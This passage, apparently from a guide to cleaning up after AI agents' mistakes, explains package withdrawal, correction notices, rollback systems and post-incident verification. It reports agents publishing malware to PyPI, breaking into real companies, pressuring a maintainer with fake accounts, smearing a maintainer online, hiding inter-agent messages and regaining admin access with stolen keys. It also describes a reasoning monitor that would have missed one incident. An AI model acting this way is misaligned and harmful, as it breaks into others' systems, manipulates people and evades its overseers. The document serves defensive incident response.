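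CERT.at also looked for deleted packages that people still used. The last legitimate version of one, umap, had been gone for about two months by the start of 2026, yet it had more than 1,000 downloads between then and March, mostly from uv's lock-file command. CERT.at checked a few other deleted packages, and most had only a handful of downloads, so projects that still depend on deleted packages may be rare.

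Passwords and keys left in deleted packages are a bigger worry. Marshall (2026, *Admin on Apache Org Exposed for 2.5 Years via Deleted PyPI Package*) recovered 678,376 files from deleted packages and found 190 credentials that still worked. One gave administrator access to the GitHub accounts of two software organisations, Apache and Astronomer, which revoked it within hours of being told. Some publishers had probably noticed that they had exposed credentials and assumed that deleting the package was enough.

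PyPI's staff told Marshall that they erase files from storage only when someone reports personal data in them. They added that deletion has limited value because mirrors continuously archive what people publish. If an agent publishes customers' addresses, the operator should delete the release, ask PyPI's staff to erase the files, and assume that copies exist elsewhere.

Under the instructions in Rust Forge, even crates.io's own staff must remove a package from the database, the index, the file storage and the documentation site, and then clear the cache that delivers downloads.

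### What removing Claude Mythos 5's package ended

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude Mythos 5 had published a harmful package to the real PyPI during a security test, one of three incidents in which its models broke into real organisations' systems. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the model's task was to break into a fictional company and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic had told the model it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake gave it access.

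In the exercise, the model read a document that told the fictional company's developers to install a Python package that didn't exist. It decided to publish a harmful package under that name and wait for the target to install it. Early on, it reasoned that doing this on the real internet would be an unacceptable attack, but then decided the internet it could see was simulated. It spent most of the session trying to register an account before it managed to publish anything.

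The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems before PyPI's automatic defences removed it. According to a later assessment by Anthropic, the model published three versions, and all 15 systems were probably scanners, which security companies use to install new packages in isolation and check them for malware. One scanner exposed its company's credentials, which the model used to get into the company's live database.

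Removing the package stopped new installations through PyPI's index. An hour is fast for PyPI, which has one full-time employee for this kind of safety work and closed 66% of malware reports within four hours in 2025, according to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook. If the package had stayed up for a day, it might have reached people who weren't looking for malware.

But removing the package couldn't cancel the stolen credentials, which would keep working until the security company changed them or they expired. It also didn't close the database connection, delete the data the model had already collected, or stop the agent. Nobody had halted the model, which was preparing another package when its session timed out.

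Removing the package also did not alert the security company to the problem. Anthropic found the incident on July 24 while reviewing old test records, and notified the affected organisations on July 27. By July 30 it had reached two of the three organisations affected across all the incidents, and neither had noticed anything. A registry can remove a package without knowing who ran it or what the package took from them, so someone else has to find those people.

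The agent's own account would not have reliably identified who installed the package. When the scanners began installing it, the model described them as scripted actors in the exercise. Anthropic later showed each output from the session separately to other copies of the model, which judged 79% of the outputs to be likely signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such signs in only about 1% of its actions. Its reasoning was persuasive enough that a newer monitor, which reads models' reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, would have missed the incident. An operator looking for victims should start with network records and registry data, and treat any machine described as "simulated" in the log as possibly real.

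### Correcting the package and warning its users

The order of the remaining work depends on what is wrong with the package. This order suits most cases:

1. **Replace exposed credentials.** Rust advises revoking leaked credentials immediately, because nobody can tell who has copied them and yanking doesn't stop them from spreading. The operator should also replace the token that the agent used to publish, or the agent may publish again.
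2. **Withdraw the bad version.** If it is harmful, this should happen at once, even if it breaks other people's programs. If it is merely faulty and no other version would suit the people who use it, the corrected version should come first.
3. **Publish a corrected version under a new, higher number.** npm never allows a publisher to reuse a version number, even after deleting the version.
4. **Issue an advisory.** This is a public notice that lists the affected versions, explains what they do and names the corrected one. Security tools can compare advisories with the versions in a project's lock file and alert its owner.
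5. **Notify known users directly.** They may include customers, the maintainers of packages that depend on this one, and the security contacts at large companies.

The corrected version needs a higher number because update tools look for newer versions. Withdrawing 2.4.1 makes 2.4.0 the newest version for new users, but a computer that already has 2.4.1 won't normally go back to 2.4.0 on its own. The quickest fix is often to republish the code from 2.4.0 as 2.4.2. A waiting period like Dependabot's could delay this correction as well as a bad release, which is another reason to issue an advisory.

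PyPI's *Yanking* strongly encourages adding a short explanation to a yanked release, because it helps users decide what to do. An explanation such as "Contains a leaked password and miscalculates delivery charges" is more useful than "broken".

After the LiteLLM and Telnyx attacks, PyPI's staff worked with both projects to replace their tokens and remove the bad releases. Each case has a numbered advisory. Both projects then adopted Trusted Publishing, in which the registry accepts new versions from a particular automated system instead of from anyone with a long-lived token. This leaves no publishing token for an agent to find or copy. Trusted Publishing doesn't help if the agent can change the code that the system publishes, so a person should still approve each release.

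### The shop's 90 downloads

The shop's agent published version 2.4.1 to PyPI at 13:45, and the employee withdraws it at 15:15. PyPI's figures show 90 downloads. Suppose the package helps other online shops calculate delivery charges, and that 2.4.1 rounds them wrongly. The agent also left the shop's database password in one of the release's files.

The employee changes the password first. The database port was open to the internet until 15:00, so for 75 minutes anyone who read that file could have logged in. An intruder with the correct password would leave no failed attempts in the log, so the employee has to look for successful logins from unfamiliar addresses.

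They then yank 2.4.1. Most new installations will fall back to 2.4.0, so little should break, and projects that ask for exactly 2.4.1 can still get it. Deleting the release would make those projects' installations fail, which would alert their owners but could also stop them from selling anything. The password no longer works and the remaining fault is a rounding error, so yanking is enough. The employee publishes the old code as 2.4.2, issues an advisory and emails the shops known to use the package.

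It would be a mistake to tell a manager that 90 systems are affected. A download means that a computer requested a file, and it may never have run it. Suppose the 90 break down like this:

| Source | Downloads | What they mean |
|---|---|---|
| Security scanners and mirrors | 40 | No shop is using these copies yet, though other people can download the package from a mirror |
| One company's build system | 38 | It downloads a fresh copy every time it tests its program, so this is one affected company |
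| Other companies | 12 | Eleven installed it on one computer each; one put it in a shared cache that supplied 400 computers |

In this example, 13 companies have installed the package, on at least 411 computers plus the build system. The shop would not see most of this. PyPI's public data can show what kind of program downloaded a file, such as a browser or an installer, but not which company downloaded it or what happened to it afterwards. Copies from a mirror or a company's cache don't appear in the download count.

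Real download figures can mislead in the same way. In the test that DevClass describes, researchers put empty packages under deleted names to keep attackers from taking the names, and these packages were downloaded nearly 200,000 times in three months. Many of the downloads came from old automated jobs that were still trying to install the deleted software.

The companies that installed 2.4.1 have to find it themselves. They should search their lock files, caches and build records for that version, and rebuild any program that includes it. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler, commenting on the Mythos 5 package, asks whether companies keep records of when and how a package entered their systems. A company without such records may be able to remove 2.4.1 but unable to tell which of its customers paid the wrong delivery charge.

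## Dealing with other organisations and people

The shop can't remove version 2.4.1 from other companies' computers, or delete outsiders' copies of anything else its agent sent them. It can delete its own copy of an email or an order, but the recipient still has one and may already have acted on it.

### Where the operator's control ends

Suppose a café chain's agent orders 500 kettles from a supplier instead of 50. The supplier's system stores the order, and within minutes the supplier's other programs may reserve the stock, issue an invoice, book a courier and order more kettles from the factory, before anyone reads the order. Deleting the order from the chain's own records doesn't stop these programs. The chain has no login to the supplier's systems and probably doesn't know about the factory. It can only ask the supplier to cancel, and the supplier then has to ask the courier and the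 factory.

People also act on what they read, usually in ways the operator can't see. A customer who gets an email saying a $90 refund is coming may spend the money, forward the email or complain about the shop online.

What an agent leaves on an outside service can also affect other agents. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* described a case from the institute's own testing in which an agent left public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, with instructions for reusing accounts it had created. Later agents found the messages and used the accounts. Stopping the first agent after it posted the messages would not have prevented this.

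### Holding messages back

Researchers who study crash recovery ran into this limit decades ago. Many systems recover by returning to a checkpoint. The programs inside the system can all go back together, but the outside world can't. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, 2002) describes the resulting *output commit* problem. A system must hold each output until it can guarantee that it will never have to return to a state from before it sent that output.

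Suppose a bank's program deducts $200 from an account, a cash machine pays out the money, and the program crashes a second later. If the program restarts from a checkpoint saved before the withdrawal, the account will still show the $200 that the customer has already taken. The bank can prevent this by saving a permanent record of the withdrawal before the machine pays out, which delays the cash only slightly.

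The problem is harder with agents because saving the program's state protects against a crash but doesn't show whether the agent should send a message. Somebody has to check the message before it goes out, or the system has to hold it long enough for somebody to notice a mistake. A ten-minute hold may be too short.

Holding outgoing emails for even a short time can help. The shop's queue sends 10 emails a minute and had sent 40 by 14:00, so it probably started sending at about 13:56. If it had held each email for ten minutes, none would have gone out before the employee stopped the agent.

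Holding every message for a day would catch more mistakes but make many messages useless. A customer who has forgotten a password needs the reset email right away, and an agent that asks a supplier a question can't finish its task until the supplier answers. The shop could send password resets immediately, hold delivery notices for ten minutes, and require a person's approval for any email that promises money. The outboxes in Atomix and Cordon release messages once a task passes its checks. A timed hold after that would give people a chance to notice what the checks missed.

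### What the operator can do after a message has gone

This table lists the available remedies, starting with the strongest.

| Remedy | When it works | What it leaves unrepaired |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel within the provider's window | The provider hasn't acted yet, or has agreed to reverse what it did | Fees, and anything other companies have already done |
| Ask the recipient to delete or reverse | The recipient agrees and can find every copy | What people remember, and copies they have passed on |
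| Send a correction | The recipient reads it and believes it | Decisions people made before it arrived |
| Notify the people affected | They can still do something to protect themselves | Any harm that has already happened |
| Pay compensation | Somebody can put a price on the loss | Lost privacy, time and reputation |

Ranking these steps by strength does not always give the right order for taking them. If an agent has leaked people's bank details, those people need to know at once, even if the operator is still asking the recipient to delete the file.

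*Cancellation windows* are often short. Gmail's "undo send" works by delaying a message for up to 30 seconds, after which the sender can't stop it. For flights booked at least a week ahead, airlines selling tickets in the United States must either let customers cancel for free for 24 hours or hold the fare for that long without payment. After a halt, the operator should list every outside order with its cancellation deadline and start with the earliest.

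*Asking for deletion or reversal* works only if the recipient is willing to help. A supplier may have to keep an invoice for tax purposes, and it can't easily tell whether a request to cancel an order comes from the operator or from a thief. The operator should write from an address the supplier already knows, give the order's reference number, and ask whom the supplier has passed the information to. Even if the supplier honestly confirms deletion, copies may remain in backups. Requests can also backfire, because asking 40 strangers to delete an attachment without reading it gives some of them a reason to open it.

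*Notification* is sometimes a legal duty. Under the EU's data protection law, an organisation generally has 72 hours after learning of a personal data breach to tell the regulator, and must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. *Compensation* is suitable for losses such as a late fee that a customer paid because of a wrong refund notice.

### Telling organisations that have noticed nothing

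Besides the package on PyPI, Anthropic's July 2026 disclosure covered two other incidents in which its models broke into real companies' systems. In one, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target. According to Anthropic's later assessment, the model downloaded all users' email addresses, read their chat histories and deleted a user's account. In the other, an internal research model got into another company's system, downloaded files and inserted a script for controlling the system remotely.

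Anthropic had reached only two of the three affected organisations by July 30, and neither had noticed anything. By September it had notified everyone affected, including the victim of a fourth incident, which happened in January but which Anthropic didn't find until August.

Such delays make repair harder. The earliest of the incidents disclosed in July dated from April. By late July, a company that keeps backups for 30 days could no longer use them to restore an account deleted in April. The victim of the January incident had even less chance of repairing the damage. The agent had changed the system's settings to make it easier to get into, so the system may have stayed exposed for months.

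A notice also has to be detailed enough to act on. A company told only that "Our AI accessed your systems" has reason to worry but doesn't know what to repair. It needs to know which account the agent deleted, where the script is, which passwords the agent saw and when this happened. Anthropic has publicly mentioned the deletion and the script, but not which account the agent deleted, where the script is or how the companies repaired the damage.

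One run's log may not cover everything a company needs to remove. Four runs of Opus 4.7 attacked the same company. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model found user accounts with names like "ctf@example.com", which Anthropic suspects other AI instances had left there. If the company removed only what that run had created, those accounts would remain.

Finding the right person to tell can take days. Some organisations list a contact for security problems in a standard website file called security.txt. If there is no such file, the notice may go to a sales inbox, where a stranger's message about a break-in looks like a scam. An operator should be ready to telephone and to prove who they are.

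The UK AI Security Institute discovered its own incident much sooner. On July 28, 2026, its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system and found that agents had been targeting real people and organisations since July 25. Most of the activity came from Claude Mythos 5. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and used fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The institute ended all the test runs within an hour of the alert, but the fake accounts and messages were on GitHub's systems. Before publishing its account on August 4, the institute worked with GitHub to remove what the agent had left and to notify the users the agent had interacted with. It has found no evidence of real-world harm.

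Notification may have been the most useful remedy for one of those people. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) describes how Sinan Can Demir, a student in Texas, warned the maintainer that the code was malicious. The agent altered the code, argued with Demir and used a second account to back itself up. Demir didn't realise he was arguing with an AI agent, and began to doubt his conclusion before further tests confirmed it. Deleting the accounts would not have told him that he had been arguing with an agent. The institute contacted him as well as the maintainer.

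The altered code is also a reason to save evidence before asking a service to delete anything. If the operator describes only the version online when the agent was stopped, people who saw the earlier version may wrongly conclude they are safe.

### What retraction did for a software maintainer

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026 an account called crabby-rathbun proposed a small change to make the library faster. Willison (2026) says the proposal was clearly AI-generated and that the account appeared to run on OpenClaw, the agent software mentioned earlier. Shambaugh closed the proposal because matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new contributions and had set this task aside for beginners. The agent then published a blog post that attacked him by name and, according to 404 Media, accused him of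 "gatekeeping".

Shambaugh, in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, estimates that about a quarter of the online comments he saw sided with the agent. This is one person's impression, and commenters may not be typical readers. He also noticed that commenters generally took the agent's side when they had followed a direct link to its post, rather than arriving through his account or the full GitHub discussion. A correction on another page would probably have missed many of these readers, so it should go at the top of the original page, at the same web address.

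The attack soon led to a second error when the news site Ars Technica published an article about it with quotations Shambaugh had never written. The site took the article down and admitted that AI had fabricated the quotations. This corrected the record and kept new readers of the site from seeing them, but it couldn't reach everyone who had already read them. An archived copy of the article is still available, and Shambaugh links to it because he needs it to show what happened. An operator should therefore ask the person harmed before deleting a false post, and give them a copy.

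The agent's own retraction seems to have achieved less. According to CoClaw, a website that discusses the case, an apology-style text later appeared under the agent's name. Such an apology doesn't identify anyone responsible for the damage or for preventing a repeat. When Shambaugh wrote his follow-up, the account was still active on GitHub and nobody had claimed it, so he had nobody to ask for a correction. The operator came forward later, according to another of his posts, which the AI Incident Database reproduces.

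### Passing repair requests between services

The remedies so far all depend on one person writing to another. In *Asynchronous Intrusion Recovery for Interconnected Web Services*, Chandra, Kim and Zeldovich (2013) proposed Aire, a system that lets web services pass repair requests to each other. They designed it for recovery from attacks, but an agent's mistake can spread between services in the same way.

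Each service that uses Aire keeps a log of the requests it received, the replies it gave and the data it read or changed. Repair then works like this:

1. An administrator marks a past request as one that should not have happened.
2. Aire returns the affected data to its state before that request.
3. It reruns the later requests that depended on the data, this time without the bad one.
4. If the rerun changes anything the service sent to another service, Aire sends that service a repair request, which may ask it to delete or replace the original request.
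5. The second service repairs its own data and passes on further requests where necessary.

The café chain would ask the supplier to replace the order for 500 kettles with one for 50. The supplier's system would rerun its later steps with the smaller number and send repair requests to the courier and the factory, so nobody at the chain would need to know that the factory existed.

Services don't have to make repairs at the same time. If the courier's system is down, the request waits until it is back. Until then, the supplier's records may show 50 and the courier's 500. Chandra and colleagues accept this mismatch because services that exchange requests already have to handle other people's changes. The courier's program would treat the correction much like a customer's change to an order.

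Aire's developers tested it on four realistic attacks. In one, a false login let an attacker post on a question-and-answer forum, which automatically copied the attacker's code to a second site. Aire removed the effects from both. The forum had also emailed a daily summary that included the attacker's post. Since Aire could not recall that email, it sent the forum's administrator a corrected version.

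Trust is a serious obstacle to using Aire widely, because anyone who can send a repair request can alter past requests. A thief with a customer's password could cancel months of genuine orders. Aire lets each service decide which repair requests to accept, and a service might accept them only from the user who made the original request. But a stopped agent's credentials should no longer work, so the operator would need another way to prove that the original request was theirs.

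Aire also uses a lot of processor time and storage. It added 19% to 30% to the processor time that typical applications used, and logged 6 to 9 kilobytes for every request. A service with a million requests a day would store an extra 6 to 9 gigabytes daily. It would carry this overhead all the time, mostly to help other organisations recover from their own mistakes. A repair also can't go past the first company that doesn't use Aire, so if the courier doesn't use it, somebody still has to telephone them.

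### Shared rollback infrastructure

In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues (2025) make a broader proposal for *rollback infrastructure*, by which they mean both the mechanisms that void or undo an agent's actions and the interfaces through which people can request this. Parts of it already exist, since banks can void fraudulent payments and social media companies can take down posts. Chan and colleagues want such services to be easier to use, able to handle many more requests, and available in areas that have none.

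Rollbacks have three suggested uses. The first is undoing what an agent did after it malfunctioned or an attacker took it over. The second is limiting the spread of harmful messages between agents. The administrators of a messaging system could unsend these messages or take them down before more agents read them. The third is making people more willing to deal with agents. For example, two users might let their agents trade on the condition that the sale is reversed if an independent monitor finds that one agent manipulated the other into breaking its rules.

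Rollbacks are more promising for some uses than for others. A bank can reverse a payment between two of its own customers because it keeps the records for both sides. Chan and colleagues also mention agents that leak sensitive information, but in that case a rollback can at best delete copies. They acknowledge that some actions are hard to undo, such as a robot causing physical harm, and suggest prevention or compensation for those.

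Merchants have good reason to resist requests to reverse orders. If a shop sells 1,000 kettles a week and customers' agents reverse 20 orders one week and 150 the next, the shop can't easily tell how many kettles to buy. Somebody also has to read the requests and decide which are justified. Chan and colleagues argue that governments could step in if the benefits outweigh these costs, as the United States did when it gave consumers a legal right to dispute fraudulent credit card charges.

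Easy reversal could also make people careless. If a merchant or a bank pays for the cleanup, a developer might spend less on preventing mistakes, and a user might stop watching the agent. Economists call this *moral hazard*. Chan and colleagues suggest insurance in which users pay a premium and part of the cost of each rollback. A user who has to pay the first $50, for example, still has a reason to check what the agent is about to buy.

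People might abuse the option to roll back an agent's actions. A customer could order a kettle, decide it was too expensive and blame the agent to get the order reversed. To check the claim, the merchant would need evidence of a malfunction, which is usually in the customer's own logs. An independent record of the agent's actions would help, but customers may not want a merchant to see everything their agent has done.

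In the same paper, Chan and colleagues also propose a more modest idea that might help sooner, which is to set up systems where people and agents could report harm that an agent has caused. These reports would help because an agent's developer often can't see its effects on others, and outsiders can't monitor an agent that runs on its user's own computer. Reports are much more useful if each agent has an ID that leads to a responsible person. With such an ID, Shambaugh could have complained to the operator instead of waiting for them to come forward.

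### The shop's 40 emails

By 16:30 the shop's employee has repaired the order records and can work out the right refund for each of the 40 customers. Sending them all the same correction would be quick, but the customers don't all have the same problem. Suppose the mail provider's log and the repaired records show this:

| Emails | What went wrong | What the employee does |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | The address no longer exists, so the email bounced | Pays the right refund and finds another way to contact the customer |
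| 24 | The email promised too little | Sends a correction |
| 12 | The email promised $15 too much | Pays the higher amount, at a total cost of $180 |
| 1 | The email contained another customer's name and address | Asks the recipient to delete it, and tells the other customer |

The employee gives the 12 customers the amounts their emails promised, so they need no second message. Correcting the amounts could easily cost the shop more than $180 in staff time and lost goodwill. If the emails had promised $1,500 too much, the shop would have to correct them, and the employee should phone those customers before they spend the money.

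The 24 corrections are good news, but some customers will read only one of the two emails. If 20 of the 24 read the first email and a quarter of those miss the second, 5 will still expect too little until the money arrives. That does little harm here, but a missed correction would do more if the first email had given the wrong date for a delivery that someone had to be home to receive.

Customers who read the correction before the first email may later open the first email and believe it. The correction should therefore include the time the first email was sent and a clear statement that the correction replaces it. Customers who never opened the first email will learn of the mistake from the correction, so it has to make sense on its own.

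An unexpected email about a refund also looks like a common kind of fraud, so the employee should include no links and ask for no bank details. The email can instead tell customers to log in to the shop as usual, where the correct amount appears beside their order. Replying in the same email thread helps people connect the two messages and makes it less likely that a business customer's software will record two separate refunds.

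The correction must not go to the other 260 customers, whose emails the employee deleted from the queue. They never saw a wrong amount, so a correction would only confuse them. They still need to know about their refunds, so the employee should send them an ordinary notice with the right figure.

The employee writes both messages, sends test copies to their own address and checks five of the amounts by hand. They then queue the messages with a ten-minute hold, in case they have also made a mistake.

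## Checking that nothing was missed

Once the shop's employee has queued the last corrections, they have dealt with everything on their list, but the list may be incomplete. One forgotten key can restore access the employee removed. OpenAI had this problem in July 2026, when its responders were still finding leftover effects more than three weeks after their first cleanup.

### What OpenAI removed and what came back

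The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a test of their hacking ability. Their test systems got software packages from a service inside OpenAI. Since May, the agents had also been using that service to leave each other messages, which OpenAI had not intended. The table uses the dates in OpenAI's August 2026 technical report.

| Date | What happened | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| July 5–6 | Responders took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and put a rebuilt version into use | Models that had used the message board, and a service that could still hold one |
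| July 8 | Agents set up a new message board, the day after testing resumed | The board and the credentials that agents later shared on it |
| July 13 | Agents obtained the service's signing key and regained administrator access | Copies of the key material |
| July 19 | Agents running on a different model found that material and regained administrator access again | New accounts, running software, and 956 stored secrets that agents had read |
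| July 20 | Responders ended six pods (small units of running software) that agents had created, disabled 311 repositories used for messages, removed 22 administrator accounts and began a full rebuild | Related models, some still running |
| July 23 | Staff reported that they had shut down all work using the related models | One saved version that they had overlooked |
| July 29 | Staff found that version and shut it down | Copies of the models, in restricted storage |

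In the first cleanup, the rebuilt service was online about five and a half hours after responders opened the incident, but the new message board appeared less than 63 hours after that. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the rebuild had cleared the old board only as a side effect. One team had seen agents using a board in late May, but the leaders of the July response did not know how important it was. Before restarting work, an operator should therefore ask why each leftover effect was there, because a rebuilt system may let agents recreate it.

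Some of what remained may have been in the model itself. While the first board existed, OpenAI had trained the agents that set up the new one. It later found that unauthorised communication between agents had become more common during a training run that contributed to this model. If the model learned the habit in training, deleting every message would not have removed it.

Anyone with a copy of a service's signing key can make new tokens that the service will accept. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes how the second model used what earlier agents had left behind to create a new administrator credential. The model did not need a surviving hidden program or old account, so responders could have deleted all of those and still left a way back in unless they also replaced the key.

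Any list of leftover effects is provisional until everything that could add to it has stopped. The agents were still adding to the list after the alert came at 12:03 UTC on July 19. Between then and 17:37, when responders began stopping the test runs, agents read the 956 secrets and created another administrator account, which responders deleted just before 01:00 the next morning.

The saved version that staff found on July 29 had been handling little traffic, which may be why they had overlooked it until then. Staff looking for busy systems could easily miss one that runs a few times a week.

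Outsiders have checked only part of this account. OpenAI hired CrowdStrike, a security company, to help validate its main findings. The research groups METR and Redwood Research published a separate review, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to look only at July 7 to 13, so their review can't show whether the July 20 cleanup was complete.

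### How Hugging Face cleaned up

Hugging Face had to clean up before it knew whose agents had broken in. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company closed the weaknesses the agents had used, rebuilt the compromised servers and replaced the affected credentials. It also began replacing other secrets as a precaution.

The precaution was sensible, because the first list of exposed secrets could have been far too short. The agents had encoded much of their traffic. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the IT consultancy noze, reports that a simple search of the logs found only 25% of the secrets. Investigators found the rest after working out the encoding. A company relying on the simple search would have replaced only that 25% and left the other secrets working.

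Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies, according to Rob T. Lee, writing for the security training organisation SANS. The agents had left test code all over its systems. Because responders could not tell this code from real rootkits (programs that hide an intruder's presence), replacing a server was easier than proving that everything on it was harmless.

A company can't replace its published software so easily, because other people already use it. Hugging Face instead checked its packages and system images against their expected *digests*, and all of them matched. A digest is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and any change to the file almost certainly produces a different code. The check is strong if the expected digests come from somewhere the agents couldn't edit.

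The same check would catch a leftover change that nothing has triggered yet. At OpenAI, an agent replaced the stored copy of a trusted system image with its own version. OpenAI found no evidence that anything ever ran the replacement, so it would have caused no suspicious activity until a test loaded it.

### Removing items or rebuilding

An operator can list an agent's leftover effects and remove them one by one, or discard the whole system and rebuild it from a known-good state. Removal is quicker when the list is short, and it keeps everyone else's work. But it deals only with the effects on the list, so the list has to be nearly perfect.

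On July 20, OpenAI's responders ended, disabled or removed 339 pods, repositories and accounts. If responders had a 99% chance of finding each of 339 items, independently of the others, their chance of finding them all would be 0.99³³⁹, or about 3%. Real searches do better, because finding one suspicious repository often leads to a hundred more with similar names. Still, with hundreds of items to find, an operator should expect to miss something.

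Removing items one by one is even less reliable while an agent is still running. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face* describes an agent that rebuilt its access whenever defenders closed one path.

The list can also contain things that never existed, because an agent's notes may describe steps it only imagined. Responders can waste hours looking for the results. For this reason, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry group, advises companies to prefer rebuilding from known-good images over reconstructing every step, and to practise doing so, since an untested image may not start. Lee, who helped write the group's post-mortem, gives the same advice. The group's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) credits the recovery partly to replacing credentials in bulk and to *immutable infrastructure*, in which staff never modify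 a running server but replace it with a new one built from a standard image.

Rebuilding has its own gaps:

- The new system may have the same weakness as the old one.
- Data copied from the old system may bring a leftover effect with it, such as an extra account in a user database.
- Copies of keys outside the system still work until someone replaces the keys.
- A rebuild does nothing about packages, messages and accounts on other companies' systems.

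Rebuilding is usually the better choice if the agent had administrator access, if the logs have gaps, or if all the data on the system also exists elsewhere. Removal is reasonable if the agent had narrow permissions and a log records everything it did. Careful operators often do both, as OpenAI did on July 20. Removing the known accounts limited the damage within hours, while the rebuild took longer but also dealt with anything nobody had found.

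The online shop can easily rebuild its website from the code and settings it has saved elsewhere. The order database is harder to restore, because the shop needs to remove the agent's changes while keeping those its customers made.

### Undoing only the agent's part

Brown and Patterson (2003), in *Undo for Operators*, built an email system that could do something like this. It recorded each user request, such as delivering a message or moving it to a folder, before the request reached the mail server. An operator who discovered a mistake could then:

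1. Rewind the whole server to a time before the mistake.
2. Repair the problem.
3. Replay the users' requests on the repaired server.

The method recovers work that an ordinary restore would lose. The operator also doesn't need a list of everything that went wrong, because the rewind removes all of it. To clean up after an agent, the operator would leave the agent's requests out of the replay. Recording requests slowed the mail server only slightly, and one disk could hold days or weeks of them.

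Replaying can produce results that differ from what users have already seen. If the repair adds a virus filter, a message that someone has already read may disappear. The system detects such differences and compensates for them, for example by explaining to the user what happened.

Rewinding everything is needlessly slow if the agent changed only a little. *Intrusion Recovery Using Selective Re-execution* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2010) describes Retro, a system designed to redo only the work that an intruder affected. While a computer runs normally, Retro records which programs read and changed which files. After an administrator identifies the unwanted action, Retro restores the files that the action changed and reruns the legitimate programs that depended on them. If a program would receive the same input as before, Retro skips it.

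If an agent adds an account to a server's user file at 13:00 and an employee adds one for a new colleague at 13:30, restoring the file to its 12:59 version removes both accounts. Retro would restore that version and then rerun the employee's command, which brings back the colleague's account but not the agent's.

The researchers tested Retro on ten attacks, and it could often repair the computer without any input from the user. But programs took 35% to 127% longer to run, and the records took up 4 to 150 gigabytes a day, depending on the workload. Few companies would accept this overhead on every server, but it might be worthwhile on the few servers that an agent can change.

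*Selective undo* of this kind helps with missed items because it follows an action's consequences automatically. If the administrator marks the command that created an account, Retro also undoes what that account did on the same computer. It can't undo an attack that nobody has noticed, and it needs records from before the agent started. Undoing effects on other computers requires a system like Aire, which passes repair requests between services.

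### Comparing the action log with the live systems

Most operators have neither tool and must check the result themselves. They can start by comparing everything recorded in the action log as created or changed by the agent with the results of a new scan of the live systems.

| Where the item appears | Likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| In both | A leftover effect that still needs work, or one the operator has decided to keep | Remove it, repair it or give it a named owner |
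| Only in the log | The action failed, someone has already removed the item, or the scan can't see it | Find out which, starting with anything the scan doesn't cover |
| Only on the live systems | Someone else created it, the agent created it indirectly, or the log has a gap | Ask for an owner, and disable it if nobody claims it |

Items that appear only in the log are easy to dismiss. On July 13, an agent proposed a change to Hugging Face's private source code, and the proposal started an automatic job. The proposal was closed and its branch deleted before any of it became part of the code. The job had already run, but a scan of the code would find nothing wrong, so only someone reading the log would know to check what the job did.

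Suppose the shop's log shows that the agent issued one API key, but the shop's systems list two keys created between 13:00 and 14:00. The code the agent deployed may have created the second key, or an intruder may have created it through the open database port. Nobody can tell from the log which happened, so the employee should disable the second key and look up what it has been used for.

It also helps to have records from outside the operator's own systems. Hugging Face's investigators recovered some of the agent's logs from the outside computer it had worked from. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's account of matching these with its own logs to reconstruct about 17,600 actions. That number includes only the actions the investigators could recover.

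Comparing findings with another affected organisation can help in the same way. On July 20 OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files they had saved from an outside account the agents had used for storage. When they contacted Hugging Face, it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own cleanup. The match helped both companies realise they were probably investigating the same incident. If OpenAI's staff had deleted the files without keeping a copy, they would have lost that evidence.

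### Testing, watching and setting a closing date

After comparing the lists, the operator should try to use the access they have withdrawn, so they need to keep a secure copy of each old credential until the tests are over. Each credential should fail on every service that used to accept it, and should still fail after the revocation delay has passed. The operator should also send the same request with a working credential to check that the service is running, because if it is down, even a credential that was never revoked will fail. If an agent may have copied a signing key, the operator should sign a harmless test token with the old key and confirm that the service rejects it.

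The next step is to watch for renewed activity. Leaving the agent's accounts disabled for a while is better than deleting them, because attempts to log in will then appear in the records under a familiar name. Lee also recommends decoys, such as fake credentials that no legitimate program would use. If one is used, the operator knows that something is still looking for access.

The operator should keep watching for longer than anything the agent might have started could stay inactive. If the agent scheduled a job for the first of each month and someone stopped the agent on the 5th, two weeks without activity wouldn't show that the job was gone. Five weeks would include its next run.

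Someone should also set a *closing date*, when a named person decides whether the cleanup is finished. Without one, people gradually stop looking, and temporary measures such as a deployment freeze may stay in place for months. For the shop, the date could be five weeks after the halt, with these conditions:

- Every item on either list is gone, repaired or assigned to an owner.
- Every withdrawn credential has failed its test.
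- Nobody has found anything new during the whole period.
- The record lists what is still unknown, such as who connected to the database during the 85 minutes without a log.

If something new turns up, the employee should look for similar items and postpone the closing date. A few items will outlast any reasonable closing date, so the employee should record them in a calendar. On July 9, for example, agents at OpenAI obtained access tokens that were valid for a year. An operator who couldn't revoke such tokens would have to watch for them until the following July.

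### Estimating what nobody has found

Both lists can miss the same item. Biologists have a similar problem when they count the fish in a lake. They mark the fish from one catch, put them back, and see how many fish in a second catch have marks. If most do, the first catch probably included most of the fish in the lake.

An operator can do the same with two independent searches. If the first finds *n*₁ items, the second finds *n*₂, and *m* items are on both lists, the estimated total *N* is:

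*N* ≈ *n*₁*n*₂ / *m*

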